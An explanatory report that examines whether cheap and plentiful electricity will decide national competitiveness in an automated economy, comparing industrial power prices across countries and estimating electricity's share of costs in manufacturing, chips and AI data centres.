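# Will cheap and abundant electricity decide which countries are competitive in an automated economy?

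## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Almost everything an economy makes requires electricity, and businesses in different countries pay different prices for it. For a long time the difference mattered mainly to industries in which energy is a large part of cost, such as aluminium, steel, basic chemicals and cement. Since about 2025 the heads of AI companies, along with some governments, have made the much broader argument that countries with cheap and plentiful electricity would be more competitive in an automated economy, one in which AI and robots do most of the work that people do now. Their reasoning is that AI models run on chips in data centres, robots run on motors, and both need power.

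"Competitive" can mean two things, and people use the word without distinguishing them. In the narrow sense, a country is competitive if it can attract and keep production, such as smelters or data centres. In the broad sense, it is competitive if its productivity and living standards are high. A country can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What the advocates have said

On 20 January 2026, Laurence Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, interviewed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Slashdot's *Energy Costs Will Decide Which Countries Win the AI Race*, drawing on CNBC, reported Nadella as claiming that GDP growth anywhere "will be directly correlated" to the cost of energy in using AI. This version, which circulated in the news, loosely paraphrases him. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of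 Microsoft* (2026), he ties GDP growth to "tokens per dollar per watt". Tokens are the units of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces, and AI companies often price their services by them. Nadella said the ratio depends on cheap energy, the grid, construction costs and the cost of the chips. He agreed, "100%", when someone (evidently Fink, though the transcript prints the question under Nadella's name) suggested that AI is costly without cheap power. But energy is only one of the factors he listed, and he offered the correlation as a conjecture ("I would claim") without data.

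Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, writing that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He expected this to happen as the production of data centres becomes automated, a condition that people who quote him tend to drop. A month earlier he had put the idea to a US Senate committee without that condition, at least in the words quoted in *AI Doesn't Need More Energy* (Luccioni, 2025), which disputes them. He also told the committee that the abundance of AI "will be limited by the abundance of energy", which is a claim about quantity rather than price.

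OpenAI's lobbying relies almost entirely on the quantity of generating capacity. Its September 2025 policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), introduced the phrase "Electron Gap" for the difference between Chinese and American power plant construction. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, repeated the warning in a letter to the White House science office on 27 October. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, he wrote, more than a third of total American capacity, while the United States added 51. (He also gave a figure of "12%" for the United States, which makes sense only as 51 divided by 429. If it were the American share of world additions, the world total would be smaller than China's alone.) Lehane asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024. OpenAI made the same case to the public with the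 line "Electrons are the new oil".

OpenAI has an interest in this view, since it buys power on a very large scale and also uses the letter to ask for tax credits, loans and faster permits. But the view is common well beyond OpenAI. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia calls AI a power-limited industry, and Google's Sundar Pichai agrees. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats dominance in electricity supply as a route to leadership in AI.

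The strongest version of the claim is roughly that machine work becomes the main input to production, its cost falls towards the cost of the electricity that drives it, and its quantity depends on how much electricity a country can supply. Electricity would then play the role in an automated economy that a skilled workforce plays today.

Many people close to the industry rank energy lower. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview that if an hour on one of Nvidia's Hopper chips costs $1.40 in total, doubling the price of power raises that to about $1.50, an increase of 7 percent. Nadella said at Davos that token prices halve every three months. At that pace, prices fall enough to offset the increase in about nine days, but they fall for everyone, so the disadvantage remains. Patel does not think the quantity of power is the main limit either.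 He expects the machines that make advanced chips to run short first, because the supply chains for generators are far simpler. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, also argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think (listed under Epoch AI's *AI energy use*).

Others put adoption first. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate hearing at which Altman spoke that the contest between the United States and China will depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. Fink said at Davos that the countries that spread AI fastest will win. Nadella said the spread of AI correlates very strongly with "one thing alone", how many people have the skill to use it. He said this in the same conversation that produced the headline about energy, so it is hard to take the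 headline as his full view.

### Kilowatts, bills and tokens

A kilowatt is a rate of electricity use, and a kilowatt-hour is the amount a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, roughly the demand of a small American city. A data centre that draws a steady gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so every extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs its owner about $88 million a year.

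An average ChatGPT query uses little electricity. Altman put the figure at 0.34 watt-hours in mid-2025, which is about 2,900 queries per kilowatt-hour. A system that works on a task for hours uses far more. Epoch AI estimates that AI accounts for only a few percent of American electricity use, but that data centres' power requirements are roughly doubling every year.

The distinction matters for the electron gap because Lehane's 429 gigawatts are capacity, the most that the new plants can produce at any moment. Their output over a year depends on how many hours they run. For wind, Patel suggests counting on perhaps 15 percent of the maximum. A comparison in gigawatts therefore overstates the lead of a country that builds mostly wind and solar.

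A business's power bill usually covers the energy itself, charges for the grid that carries it, and taxes or levies. Grid charges often depend on the customer's highest draw in kilowatts as well as on kilowatt-hours used, and many governments exempt large factories from some of the charges. Wholesale prices leave out much of this bill, so the relevant price for a firm's decisions is the delivered industrial price, which is the total it pays per kilowatt-hour after any exemptions.

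Compute is the processing work that chips do, here mainly to train and run AI models. The number of tokens produced per kilowatt-hour of electricity depends on the chip, the model and the cooling, so two countries with the same power price can have quite different costs per token.

### Cheap power and available power

Abundance means how much additional power a user can get, reliably and soon, whatever its price. It needs a separate term because a shortage of grid power leads to a wait, rather than the higher price it would cause in a textbook market. Regulators set many of the charges, and utilities take new customers largely in turn. The industry wants what it calls "speed to power", which means how soon a new site can get the electricity it needs. Lehane cited a transmission line in the American Midwest that took 13 years to complete, and wrote that lead times for critical equipment often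 exceed two years.

Rather than wait for a grid connection, many companies now generate their own power on site, "behind the meter", which according to Patel almost always costs more. He expects about half of the capacity that data centres add towards the end of the decade to come this way. Efficient gas turbines cost around $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity, and he thinks plants at up to $3,500 still make sense. Buyers who will pay double to start sooner care a great deal about getting power and rather little about its price. Their behaviour supports the claim that abundant electricity matters but undercuts the claim that cheap electricity does, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

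### Do countries compete at all?

The best-known objection to calling countries "competitive" is Krugman's argument in *Competitiveness* (1994) that countries do not compete as firms do. A firm that cannot pay its workers and suppliers closes, whereas a country does not go out of business. Coca-Cola's gain is mostly Pepsi's loss, but large economies are each other's customers and suppliers, so one country's growth gives the others bigger markets and cheaper imports.

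Krugman also proposed a way to test whether foreign competition was holding down American living standards. If it were, the country would have to give up more and more exports for the same imports, and its purchasing power would grow more slowly than its output. From 1959 to 1973, output per worker-hour grew 1.85 percent a year and purchasing power per hour grew 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990, when living standards stagnated, the rates were 0.73 and 0.65 percent. Slower productivity growth at home therefore explained nearly all of the slowdown. Krugman concluded that "competitiveness" in the broad sense is mostly another word for productivity.

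The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2011), a Washington think tank, called Krugman's argument flatly wrong and cited its own ranking, in which the United States came last of 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation. But a low ranking does not show that other countries' progress made Americans poorer, which is the claim Krugman disputed. A more careful reply, *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, holds that policy-makers never understood "competitiveness" quite as he assumed, and its title identifies the pursuit of low costs in particular as the danger. Providing cheap power to industry is one such pursuit. ITIF's *Europe's Competitiveness Crisis Requires More Than Technocratic Tinkering* (2026) supports it on the narrow ground that high energy costs hurt European exporters.

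The electricity claim could be true despite Krugman's objection, for two reasons. First, his test allows for a country that must export more to pay for the same imports, as a fuel importer must when fuel prices rise. The US figures up to 1990 are little evidence about such a country. Second, he granted that countries compete for status and power. AlterNet's *US allies facing dire threat MAGA isn't telling you about* reports that he wrote in 2026 that Europe should worry about the geopolitics of American and Chinese leadership in technology. Much of the electron-gap argument is about this rivalry, and that part could be right even if Chinese power plants did Americans no economic harm.

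Nadella said that David Ricardo "was not wrong" about comparative advantage. Suppose a worker in Northland can make either 10 tonnes of aluminium or 5 machines a year, and a worker in Southland either 4 tonnes or 4 machines. Northland has an absolute advantage in both, perhaps because its power is cheap. But Northland gives up two tonnes of aluminium for each machine it makes, while Southland gives up only one. If Northland moves two workers from machines to aluminium and Southland moves three the other way, the two countries together gain 8 tonnes and 2 machines a year. Southland therefore has the comparative advantage in machines, and can export them despite its expensive power if its wages are low enough to compensate.

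By Ricardo's argument about comparative advantage, cheap electricity affects what a country exports more than whether it can export. But the argument works best when capital does not move between countries. A company that can put the same chips in either of two countries will compare absolute costs.

### Five conditions

For the claim to hold in full, five things have to be true.

1. Price gaps between countries are large, and they last. An investor in a plant that will run for thirty years gets little from a discount that ends in three.
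2. Electricity is a large part of cost, or else a hard limit on output. Economists call spending on electricity divided by the total cost of a product its cost share.
3. Production moves in response. Firms may instead save power, accept lower profits or stay near their customers and suppliers.
4. The host country keeps the gain. Hosting means having data centres on one's territory, and the owners and users of the AI inside them may live elsewhere.
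5. Automation strengthens all this. It would do so if electricity took over part of what firms now spend on wages, and much less if the money went to chips, land or the owners of AI models.

The second and third are multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that power costs 30 percent less in one country than elsewhere. If electricity is 2 percent of a product's cost, the saving is 0.6 percent of the total; if it is 40 percent, the saving is 12 percent. How much output rises depends on the elasticity, which here is the percentage increase in output when cost falls by one percent. If the elasticity were 2, output would rise by about 1 percent for the first product and 24 percent for the second. This arithmetic does not apply when a firm cannot get the power it needs. A site with a 100-megawatt connection cannot run 200 megawatts of chips at any price, and the firm loses the value of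 the missing output, which may be many times the cost of the missing electricity.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. For example, price gaps may be wide and permanent even if most products take hardly any electricity to make, and data centres may locate where power is cheap but send their profits abroad. The narrow sense of competitiveness requires only the first three conditions, but the broad sense also requires the fourth if the gain comes from attracting production.

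The broad sense could also hold without relocation, because cheap power lowers costs for the households and firms already in a country. Altman told the Senate committee that quality of life rises every time the cost of energy falls, in an exchange published by the Office of Senator John Curtis as *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*. If he is right, a country has good reason to want cheap electricity whatever its rivals pay, but that argument is about productivity and doesn't depend on countries competing.

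## How much do electricity prices and supplies differ between countries, and will the gaps last?

Electricity costs large European factories about twice as much as American ones. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* that energy-intensive industry in the European Union paid on average over twice the US price in 2025, and about 50 percent more than the Chinese price. *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026), from the EU's agency for energy regulators (ACER), gives almost the same ratio to the United States, with large EU users paying €151 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) in the first half of 2025 and US industry paying €74.

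Prices for individual countries are harder to compare because statistical offices publish them for customers of different sizes. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed the IEA's 2024 estimates for energy-intensive users. The Brussels Times' *EU's non-household electricity costs drop 3.5%, yet rates surge in some nations* gives Eurostat's prices for mid-sized firms, and the European Commission's *New Quarterly Report on European Electricity markets Q2 2025* (2026) covers small ones. British figures come from the UK government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2026) and from Nesta, a research foundation, which also quotes a government estimate of what the most electricity-intensive firms pay after relief. The table converts all prices to US cents at $1.13 to the euro and $1.32 to the pound, roughly the average rates for 2025.

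| Country | Customer | Period | US cents per kWh | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Energy-intensive industry | 2024 | 6.3 | Dawn |
| United States | Industry in general | First half 2025 | 8.4 | ACER |
| China | Energy-intensive industry | 2024 | 7.7 | Dawn |
| Norway | Energy-intensive industry | 2024 | 4.7 | Dawn |
| Sweden | 500–2,000 MWh a year | Second half 2025 | 11.0 | The Brussels Times |
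| Germany | Energy-intensive, after relief | 2026 | 7.9 | Nesta |
| Germany | 500–2,000 MWh a year | Second half 2025 | 25.6 | The Brussels Times |
| France | Energy-intensive, after relief | 2026 | 9.1 | Nesta |
| France | 20–500 MWh a year | Second quarter 2025 | 24.1 | European Commission |
| United Kingdom | Energy-intensive, after relief | 2026 | 11.4 | Nesta |
| United Kingdom | Average manufacturer | First quarter 2026 | 23.1 | UK government |
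| EU average | 70,000–150,000 MWh a year | First half 2025 | 17.1 | ACER |

The nearest comparable figure for Japan is the wholesale price, which was about 7.6 cents in 2025, compared with 9.5 in the EU. Japanese factories pay grid charges and taxes on top of that. These comparisons leave out the Gulf states, which people often name as winners from cheap energy, because none of them belongs to the IEA or reports to Eurostat.

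The two German rows differ by a factor of three, more than the gap between the EU and the United States. ACER found that industrial prices also differed more than threefold among Texas, New York and California, and that the most expensive of the three was above the EU average. Poor countries don't necessarily have cheap power either. Energy-intensive firms in Pakistan paid about 13.5 cents in 2024, compared with an EU average of 11.5 in the same set of figures.

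### Why list prices mislead

Britain often tops these rankings. It had the highest industrial price in 2024 among the 25 IEA members that reported one, according to the UK government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2025). Ofgem's *State of the Market* (2026) puts the price for medium-sized British businesses 92 percent above the EU median. Full Fact's *Does the UK have the ‘most expensive’ electricity in the world?* (2025) points out that the data cover only the EU and a group of other developed economies, so they can't show that Britain's electricity is the most expensive in the world, as British politicians have claimed.

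Electricity prices also vary widely between businesses in the same country. In Britain, the largest manufacturers paid around 12 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2025, while small ones paid over 25 pence. Nesta attributes the difference to bargaining power, flexible use and government support for about 500 of the most electricity-intensive firms. In Germany, a firm that qualifies for every exemption may pay a third of what a mid-sized firm nearby pays.

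Long contracts widen the range further. A smelter that signed a fifteen-year deal with a hydropower company pays the contract price whatever happens on the market, and official averages mix such deals with ones signed last month. Price statistics also leave out the costs of firms that generate their own power. Some of the largest American users have confidential contracts with their utilities, often at a deep discount. The Chinese figure is less reliable than it looks, because ACER, which takes its Chinese data from the IEA, notes that they are based on prices in Inner Mongolia, a coal-rich region. Factories on the coast may well pay more.

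### How a price comes about

In most of Europe and much of the United States, power plants sell into an auction, which Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026) describe in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. Each plant's owner offers power at the plant's running cost, which is mostly fuel. The grid operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets demand. The last accepted offer sets the price that every running plant receives.

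In Europe, the last plant needed to meet demand often burns gas. Gas cost European buyers an average of €36 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Gas and electricity market reports*. A typical gas plant turns 55 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so the fuel for one megawatt-hour of electricity cost about €65. The owner also needed permits for 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide at around €75 a tonne, which added €28 and brought the total to €93. Gas costs about a third as much in the United States, and most American plants pay nothing for carbon, so an equally efficient plant there could run for about €22 per megawatt-hour.

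Actual wholesale prices differ by less than this, roughly two to one, because less efficient plants set the American price in many hours, and in many European hours no gas plant sets the price. Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity* estimates that gas sets the price 36 percent of the time in the EU and only 7 percent in France, which has a large nuclear fleet. In Britain in 2021, gas set the price 97 percent of the time, although gas plants supplied only 43 percent of the country's power. Much of the variation in prices within Europe comes from differences in how often gas sets the price. In 2025 the average wholesale price was €41 per megawatt-hour in Finland and €116 in Italy.

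Old hydropower and nuclear plants are cheap to run and usually already paid off. Where power is sold by auction, however, customers benefit only in the hours when there is enough of this power to make gas unnecessary. In other hours the owners receive the gas price and keep the difference between it and their costs, unless the state or a long contract passes it on to customers. The difference can be large. Balkan Green Energy News' *Von der Leyen* reports the European Commission president's figures for 2025: €100 per megawatt-hour for power from gas, €50 to €60 for nuclear and €34 for renewables. Many American utilities instead charge their costs plus a return on investment approved by regulators, so a plant that has been paid off lowers bills directly.

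Grid charges and taxes come on top of the wholesale price. Energy and its supply made up 63 percent of energy-intensive firms' electricity bills in the euro area in 2024, and grid charges and taxes made up the rest, according to European Central Bank researchers cited in Kiprinform's *ECB says high electricity prices are hindering EU electrification drive*. Local conditions can make the grid very expensive. In California, utilities' spending on preventing wildfires and repairing the damage adds about 4 cents to each kilowatt-hour.

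The transatlantic gap in delivered prices is €77 (€151 against €74). Wholesale prices account for about €42 of that, a little over half, and the rest comes from grid charges, taxes and suppliers' margins. For the energy-intensive users in the IEA's estimates, the whole gap in 2024 was 5.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €46 per megawatt-hour. That is close to the wholesale gap, which suggests that European governments have already exempted these users from most of the taxes and charges they can waive.

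### How much power each economy has

China generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than the United States and the EU together. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The United States used 4,051 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the EU generates about 2,700 a year.

The difference in growth is larger. Chinese demand rose by 5.2 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). That is around 500 terawatt-hours. American demand rose by 238 terawatt-hours from 2019 to 2025, including perhaps 100 in 2025. Chinese demand therefore grew by about five times as much as American demand in 2025. Lehane's capacity figures give a larger ratio, of more than eight to one.

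The EU installed close to 70 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2025, a record and more than the total capacity the United States added in 2024. Its renewable output still fell slightly in 2025 because winds were weak and rainfall was low. Electricity consumption in the EU grew by only 1 percent and remains below its 2019 to 2022 average, so Europe has not yet had to supply much new demand.

In 2021 American utilities forecast that peak demand for electricity would grow by 24 gigawatts over five years. By 2024 the forecast was 166 gigawatts, with data centres accounting for more than half of the growth. Some of these data centres will never open, since nobody knows how much power AI will need. But the largest American grid operator, PJM, which serves 13 states from Virginia to Illinois, is already short of capacity. Its auction for 2026–27 left it 6.6 gigawatts below its target for reserves.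 Electricity is therefore less abundant in the United States than prices there suggest, even before counting the wait for a grid connection.

### Two gas shocks

Electricity has long cost more in Europe than in America, but the gap used to be smaller. In 2015 large EU users paid 58 percent more than American industry, according to ACER. The gap reached 172 percent after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because European gas prices soared while costs rose much less for American power plants, which burn domestic gas. By early 2025 it had fallen only to 104 percent. EU prices have also risen relative to China's, from about 20 percent higher in 2019, according to IEA figures in Balkan Green Energy News (2025), to about 50 percent higher now.

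A second shock came in 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q2-2026* (2026) estimates that this cut off nearly 20 percent of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled so that ships can carry it. In the second quarter, wholesale power prices in the EU and Japan were more than 30 percent higher than a year earlier. Prices rose by less than 10 percent in India and were about the same in the United States.

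Europe did better in 2026 than in 2022. Eurelectric's *Electricity weathered energy shocks in 2026* (2026) stresses that gas prices nearly doubled while electricity prices did not. Eurelectric is the power industry's lobby, but the IEA's 30 percent figure is consistent with this. Fraunhofer ISE (2026), a German solar research institute, calculates that the exchange price of electricity in April would have been 76 percent higher if renewables had not contributed so much. This probably overstates their long-run effect, since a Germany without wind and solar would have built other power plants. Still, the spring of 2026 is decent evidence that renewables can weaken the link between gas and power prices, at least in the sunnier half of the year.

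Two trends in the gas trade could narrow the gap. Before the Hormuz crisis, ACER expected new LNG projects to add twice the EU's current imports to world supply by 2030, which would make gas cheaper in Europe. Many of those projects are American, and Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) warns that growing exports will expose US power prices to world gas prices. Spring 2026 was an early test, and American power prices hardly moved. A full export terminal can't ship more gas however high the foreign price, which protects American buyers until companies build more terminals. Even then, European buyers will still pay more than Americans for the same gas because chilling and shipping it costs money.

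### Does growing demand raise prices?

Data centres could erode America's advantage in electricity prices, though new demand can push prices either way. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so adding customers reduces each one's share. But if the new customers need plants and lines that cost more than the existing ones, and everyone shares the bill, the average price rises.

Until recently, electricity prices in the United States tended to fall in states where demand grew and rise where it shrank, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), prepared with the consultancy Brattle. The pattern seems to hold even in states with many data centres. Rivera Rivota and colleagues reach the same conclusion for 2019 to 2024, with funding from the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres. Utilities were mostly replacing old equipment in those years,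 and new customers helped to pay for it. However, companies prefer to build where power is cheap, so low prices may have caused the growth.

PJM is the main exception. Besides paying for energy, it pays plant owners to promise that their plants will be available, at a price set by auction. That price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026 and $334 for 2027. For a factory that draws power steadily, $334 adds 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.1 cents at the 2024 price. Without a temporary cap negotiated by Pennsylvania's governor, one of the auctions would have ended near $530. PJM's demand forecast had risen by 5.2 gigawatts, almost all of it from data centres.

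An extra 1.3 cents is about 15 percent of the average American industrial price, a serious increase for the firms that pay it, but only about a seventh of the price gap with large EU users. The effect is hard to see nationally so far. Berkeley Lab found that industrial rates rose 27 percent between 2019 and 2025, barely faster than inflation, although rates for all customers outpaced inflation by 2.6 percent in 2025 alone (Utility Dive, 2026).

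Whether the PJM increase spreads depends largely on who pays for new plants and lines. In 2024 utilities in seven PJM states charged their customers $4.3 billion for transmission projects that connect data centres. Oregon now requires a separate rate for data centres, and in January 2026 the Trump administration and 13 governors pressed PJM to make technology companies fund new plants under 15-year contracts. Such rules protect other industries from higher prices, but data centres will pay more than the average American price, so the average is a poor guide to what an AI company will pay.

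### Governments can hide a gap for some users

Germany and Britain have similar electricity markets, but Germany has long charged households more so it can charge large factories less. From 2008 to 2023, German households paid on average 2.8 times as much per kilowatt-hour as very large industrial users, compared with 2.5 times in France and 1.6 times in Britain, according to Nesta.

Britain is moving toward Germany's approach. Its Industry Supercharger scheme exempts about 500 businesses from many levies and, from 2026, refunds 90 percent of their network charges. This saves them 3 to 4 pence per kilowatt-hour and costs about £420 million a year. A firm qualifies only if its electricity bill exceeds 20 percent of the value it adds and its industry is both electricity-intensive and exposed to trade. The government is preparing another scheme that would cut the price by up to 4 pence per kilowatt-hour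 for around 7,000 manufacturers. The industry group Make UK estimates that it would cost about £1 billion.

None of this makes electricity cheaper to produce. Other customers pay for the Supercharger through their bills, including £1.70 to £2 per megawatt-hour from businesses that don't qualify. The cost also rises steeply as a scheme covers more users. Nesta estimates that halving the bills of every industry that spends more than 2 percent of its output on electricity would cost £5.6 billion a year. Such relief works while the favoured users are a small part of demand. If data centres and automated factories became a large part of demand, too few other customers would be left to pay for it. A government can also withdraw the relief at any budget.

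### Will cheap solar power and batteries close the gaps?

China sells solar panels and batteries to almost every country. Gas prices differ threefold between continents, while this equipment costs roughly the same everywhere, so replacing gas with solar power ought to narrow the gaps in electricity prices. It ought also to favor places with strong sun and cheap land.

So far solar power has mostly made prices vary more over the day. In the first half of 2026, wholesale prices were below zero in 17 percent of hours in Spain and about 20 percent in California and South Australia, usually because there was more solar or wind power than anyone could use. After sunset, gas plants take over and prices rise. During the June heatwave, the gap between midday and evening prices reached $600 per megawatt-hour in several European markets. A factory or data centre that runs around the clock pays both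 prices, so low midday prices reduce only part of its bill.

Batteries carry midday power into the evening, and companies installed roughly 110 gigawatts of them worldwide in 2025 (Razzouk, 2026, *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*). Australia is the best evidence that this can lower the average price. Its wholesale price fell by 30 percent to $49 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, during a world gas shock, according to IEA figures in *Local energy prices plummet* (Climate Control News, 2026). New batteries had tripled the amount of energy moved from daytime to evening. The fall brought Australia's price close to the American wholesale price, after years well above it. However, the figures cover only half a year, and the period used for comparison included a very expensive June, when wind was low and several plants broke down.

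Northern countries will find it harder to rely on solar power and batteries. Batteries that store power for a few hours can cover an evening but not a dark winter, so Germany and Britain will still need wind, nuclear power, imports or gas for months at a time. Sweden, Norway and Finland already have low prices without much sun, thanks to hydropower and, in Sweden and Finland, nuclear plants.

Sunshine doesn't guarantee a low delivered price either. California has abundant solar power and one of the largest battery fleets in the world, but its customers paid an average of over 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, while those in North Dakota paid under 9. California's grid costs have outweighed the savings from cheap midday power. A company that installs its own panels and batteries next to its factory can avoid much of that cost, so it may benefit from a sunny site well before the advantage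 shows up in national average prices.

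## How much of the cost of goods and computing is electricity?

A large European factory pays about twice as much per kilowatt-hour as an American one, but its products don't cost twice as much to make, because electricity is only part of their cost. If electricity makes up a share *s* of a product's cost and the price of electricity rises by *x* percent, the product's cost rises by at most *s* × *x* percent. At a 5 percent share, doubling the price of electricity adds at most 5 percent. The increase reaches that limit if the firm changes nothing and is smaller if it finds ways to save power. If the price of electricity falls by *x* percent instead, the product's cost falls by at least *s* × *x* percent, because the firm can also switch to using more electricity.

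### Factories and offices

Aluminium is the extreme case. Smelters use an electric current to separate the metal from oxygen, which takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. The metal sold for roughly $2,600 a tonne in 2025. At the 17.1 cents per kilowatt-hour that large EU users pay on average, the electricity alone would cost $2,394, leaving about $200 for ore, carbon and wages. No smelter can survive on that, so European smelters depend on long contracts, hydropower or state aid. At Norway's 4.7 cents, the electricity costs $658, about a third of the total cost if everything else comes to $1,400.

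Steelmakers that melt scrap in electric furnaces need only about 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne. In the chemical industry, electricity's share of costs varies widely. Making chlorine takes around 2,500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, and this electricity is often half the cost of running the plant, while ammonia makers spend far more on natural gas than on electricity.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, told investors in April 2024 that a 25 percent rise in its Taiwanese power price would take 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points off its gross margin. Dividing the margin loss by the price rise implies that electricity costs TSMC about 3 percent of its sales.

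*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the average draw of American industry as a whole at 120 gigawatts in 2025, or about 1,050 terawatt-hours over the year. At 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $88 billion, or 1.2 percent of factory sales of about $7 trillion. This share is slightly too high because the electricity figure includes mines and farms. American service businesses pay more for electricity, around 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, but spend only about half a percent of their revenue on it.

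The table gives round figures for electricity as a percentage of sales. If a firm makes a profit, this is a little lower than electricity's share of its costs. The two prices are the average for American industry and the average for large users in the EU.

| Product | Share of sales at 8.4 cents | Share of sales at 17.1 cents | Typical operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium from ore | 45% | 92% | 5–15% |
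| Steel from scrap | 6% | 12% | 5–10% |
| Chemicals, all kinds | 2% | 4% | 5–12% |
| Advanced chips (TSMC) | 3% | 5% | 40–50% |
| Cars (the car maker's own plants) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4–8% |
| All US manufacturing | 1.2% | 2.5% | 8–10% |

Profit margins matter because a firm whose foreign competitors have cheap power can't raise its prices to cover a higher electricity bill. Moving from the American to the European price would cost a scrap steelmaker about 6 percent of sales, which is most or all of its profit. It would cost TSMC 2 or 3 percent of sales, but TSMC's profit margin is more than 40 percent. So although electricity is a fairly similar share of both firms' costs, only the steelmaker has reason to worry about its price. Car makers also have thin margins, but their electricity bills are so small that the change would hardly affect them.

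These shares leave out the electricity used to make the parts and materials a firm buys. A car maker uses perhaps 1,200 kilowatt-hours per car in its own plants. If the car contains 180 kilograms of aluminium made from ore, smelters used another 2,500 kilowatt-hours to produce it. A worldwide rise in power prices would eventually raise what the car maker pays for aluminium, but a rise in Germany alone would not, because aluminium trades at a world price and German car makers pay about what Korean ones do. Comparisons between countries should therefore usually count only the firm's own electricity and that of suppliers who have to be nearby.

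### An hour of computing

An hour of training on one H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers in 2023 and 2024, costs 5.5 cents in electricity when power is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 22 cents when it is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses an average draw of 7.3 kilowatts for a server training a model on eight H100s. That is 0.91 kilowatts per chip, or 1.1 after adding 20 percent for cooling and losses.

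Customers paid $2.74 an hour to rent an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The implied rate was $2.95 by 28 November, according to the outlet's *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rent, electricity costs the owner 2 percent of revenue where power is cheap and 7 percent where it is four times as expensive.

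Rent includes the owner's profit, so electricity is a larger share of the cost of owning and running the chip. Patel's figures imply that everything except power costs about $1.30 an hour. The total is then about $1.36 an hour with electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour and $1.52 at 20 cents, which is 12 percent more.

Newer chips do far more work per kilowatt-hour, but each one also draws more power. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat* gives the rack's rated power as 132 kilowatts, which is 2.2 kilowatts per chip after adding the same 20 percent overhead. At full load, each chip's electricity costs 11 cents an hour with power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 44 cents with power at 20 cents. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the hourly rent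 of the B200, a Blackwell chip sold in ordinary servers, at $3.68 in April 2026, while EconoTimes had it at $9.52 in late November. Rents rose during 2026, but different methods probably explain some of the gap. With power at 20 cents, electricity would be 12 percent of the lower rent and 5 percent of the higher one.

Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the annual cost of a whole data centre with 1 gigawatt of Blackwell servers, which Epoch AI estimates at $8.5 billion. The servers run at 71 percent of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to their electricity use, so the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $590 million. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the servers alone at 60 percent of the total. Raising the electricity price from 5 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would increase the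 annual total by 13 percent, from about $8.3 billion to $9.3 billion.

Other uncertainties are larger than that $1 billion. In the same model, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The electricity estimate may also be somewhat low. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites the brokerage Bernstein's figure of $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is the cost of drawing a full gigawatt every hour of the year. Using that figure in Epoch AI's model would make electricity 14 percent of the cost.

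theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, calls the low percentage "a trap". One of its reasons is that chips dominate the total, and an owner has already paid for them. It cites an estimate for a cluster of 24,576 H100s owned by Meta, in which energy is about 9 percent of total cost over four years but 32 percent of cash operating costs. The second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to keep a chip running. At today's rents the answer is easy, since even 22 cents of electricity is small beside $2.95. Old chips are a different matter. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, and if rents eventually fall to a few tens of cents, owners with cheap power will be able to keep their chips running after others have switched theirs off.

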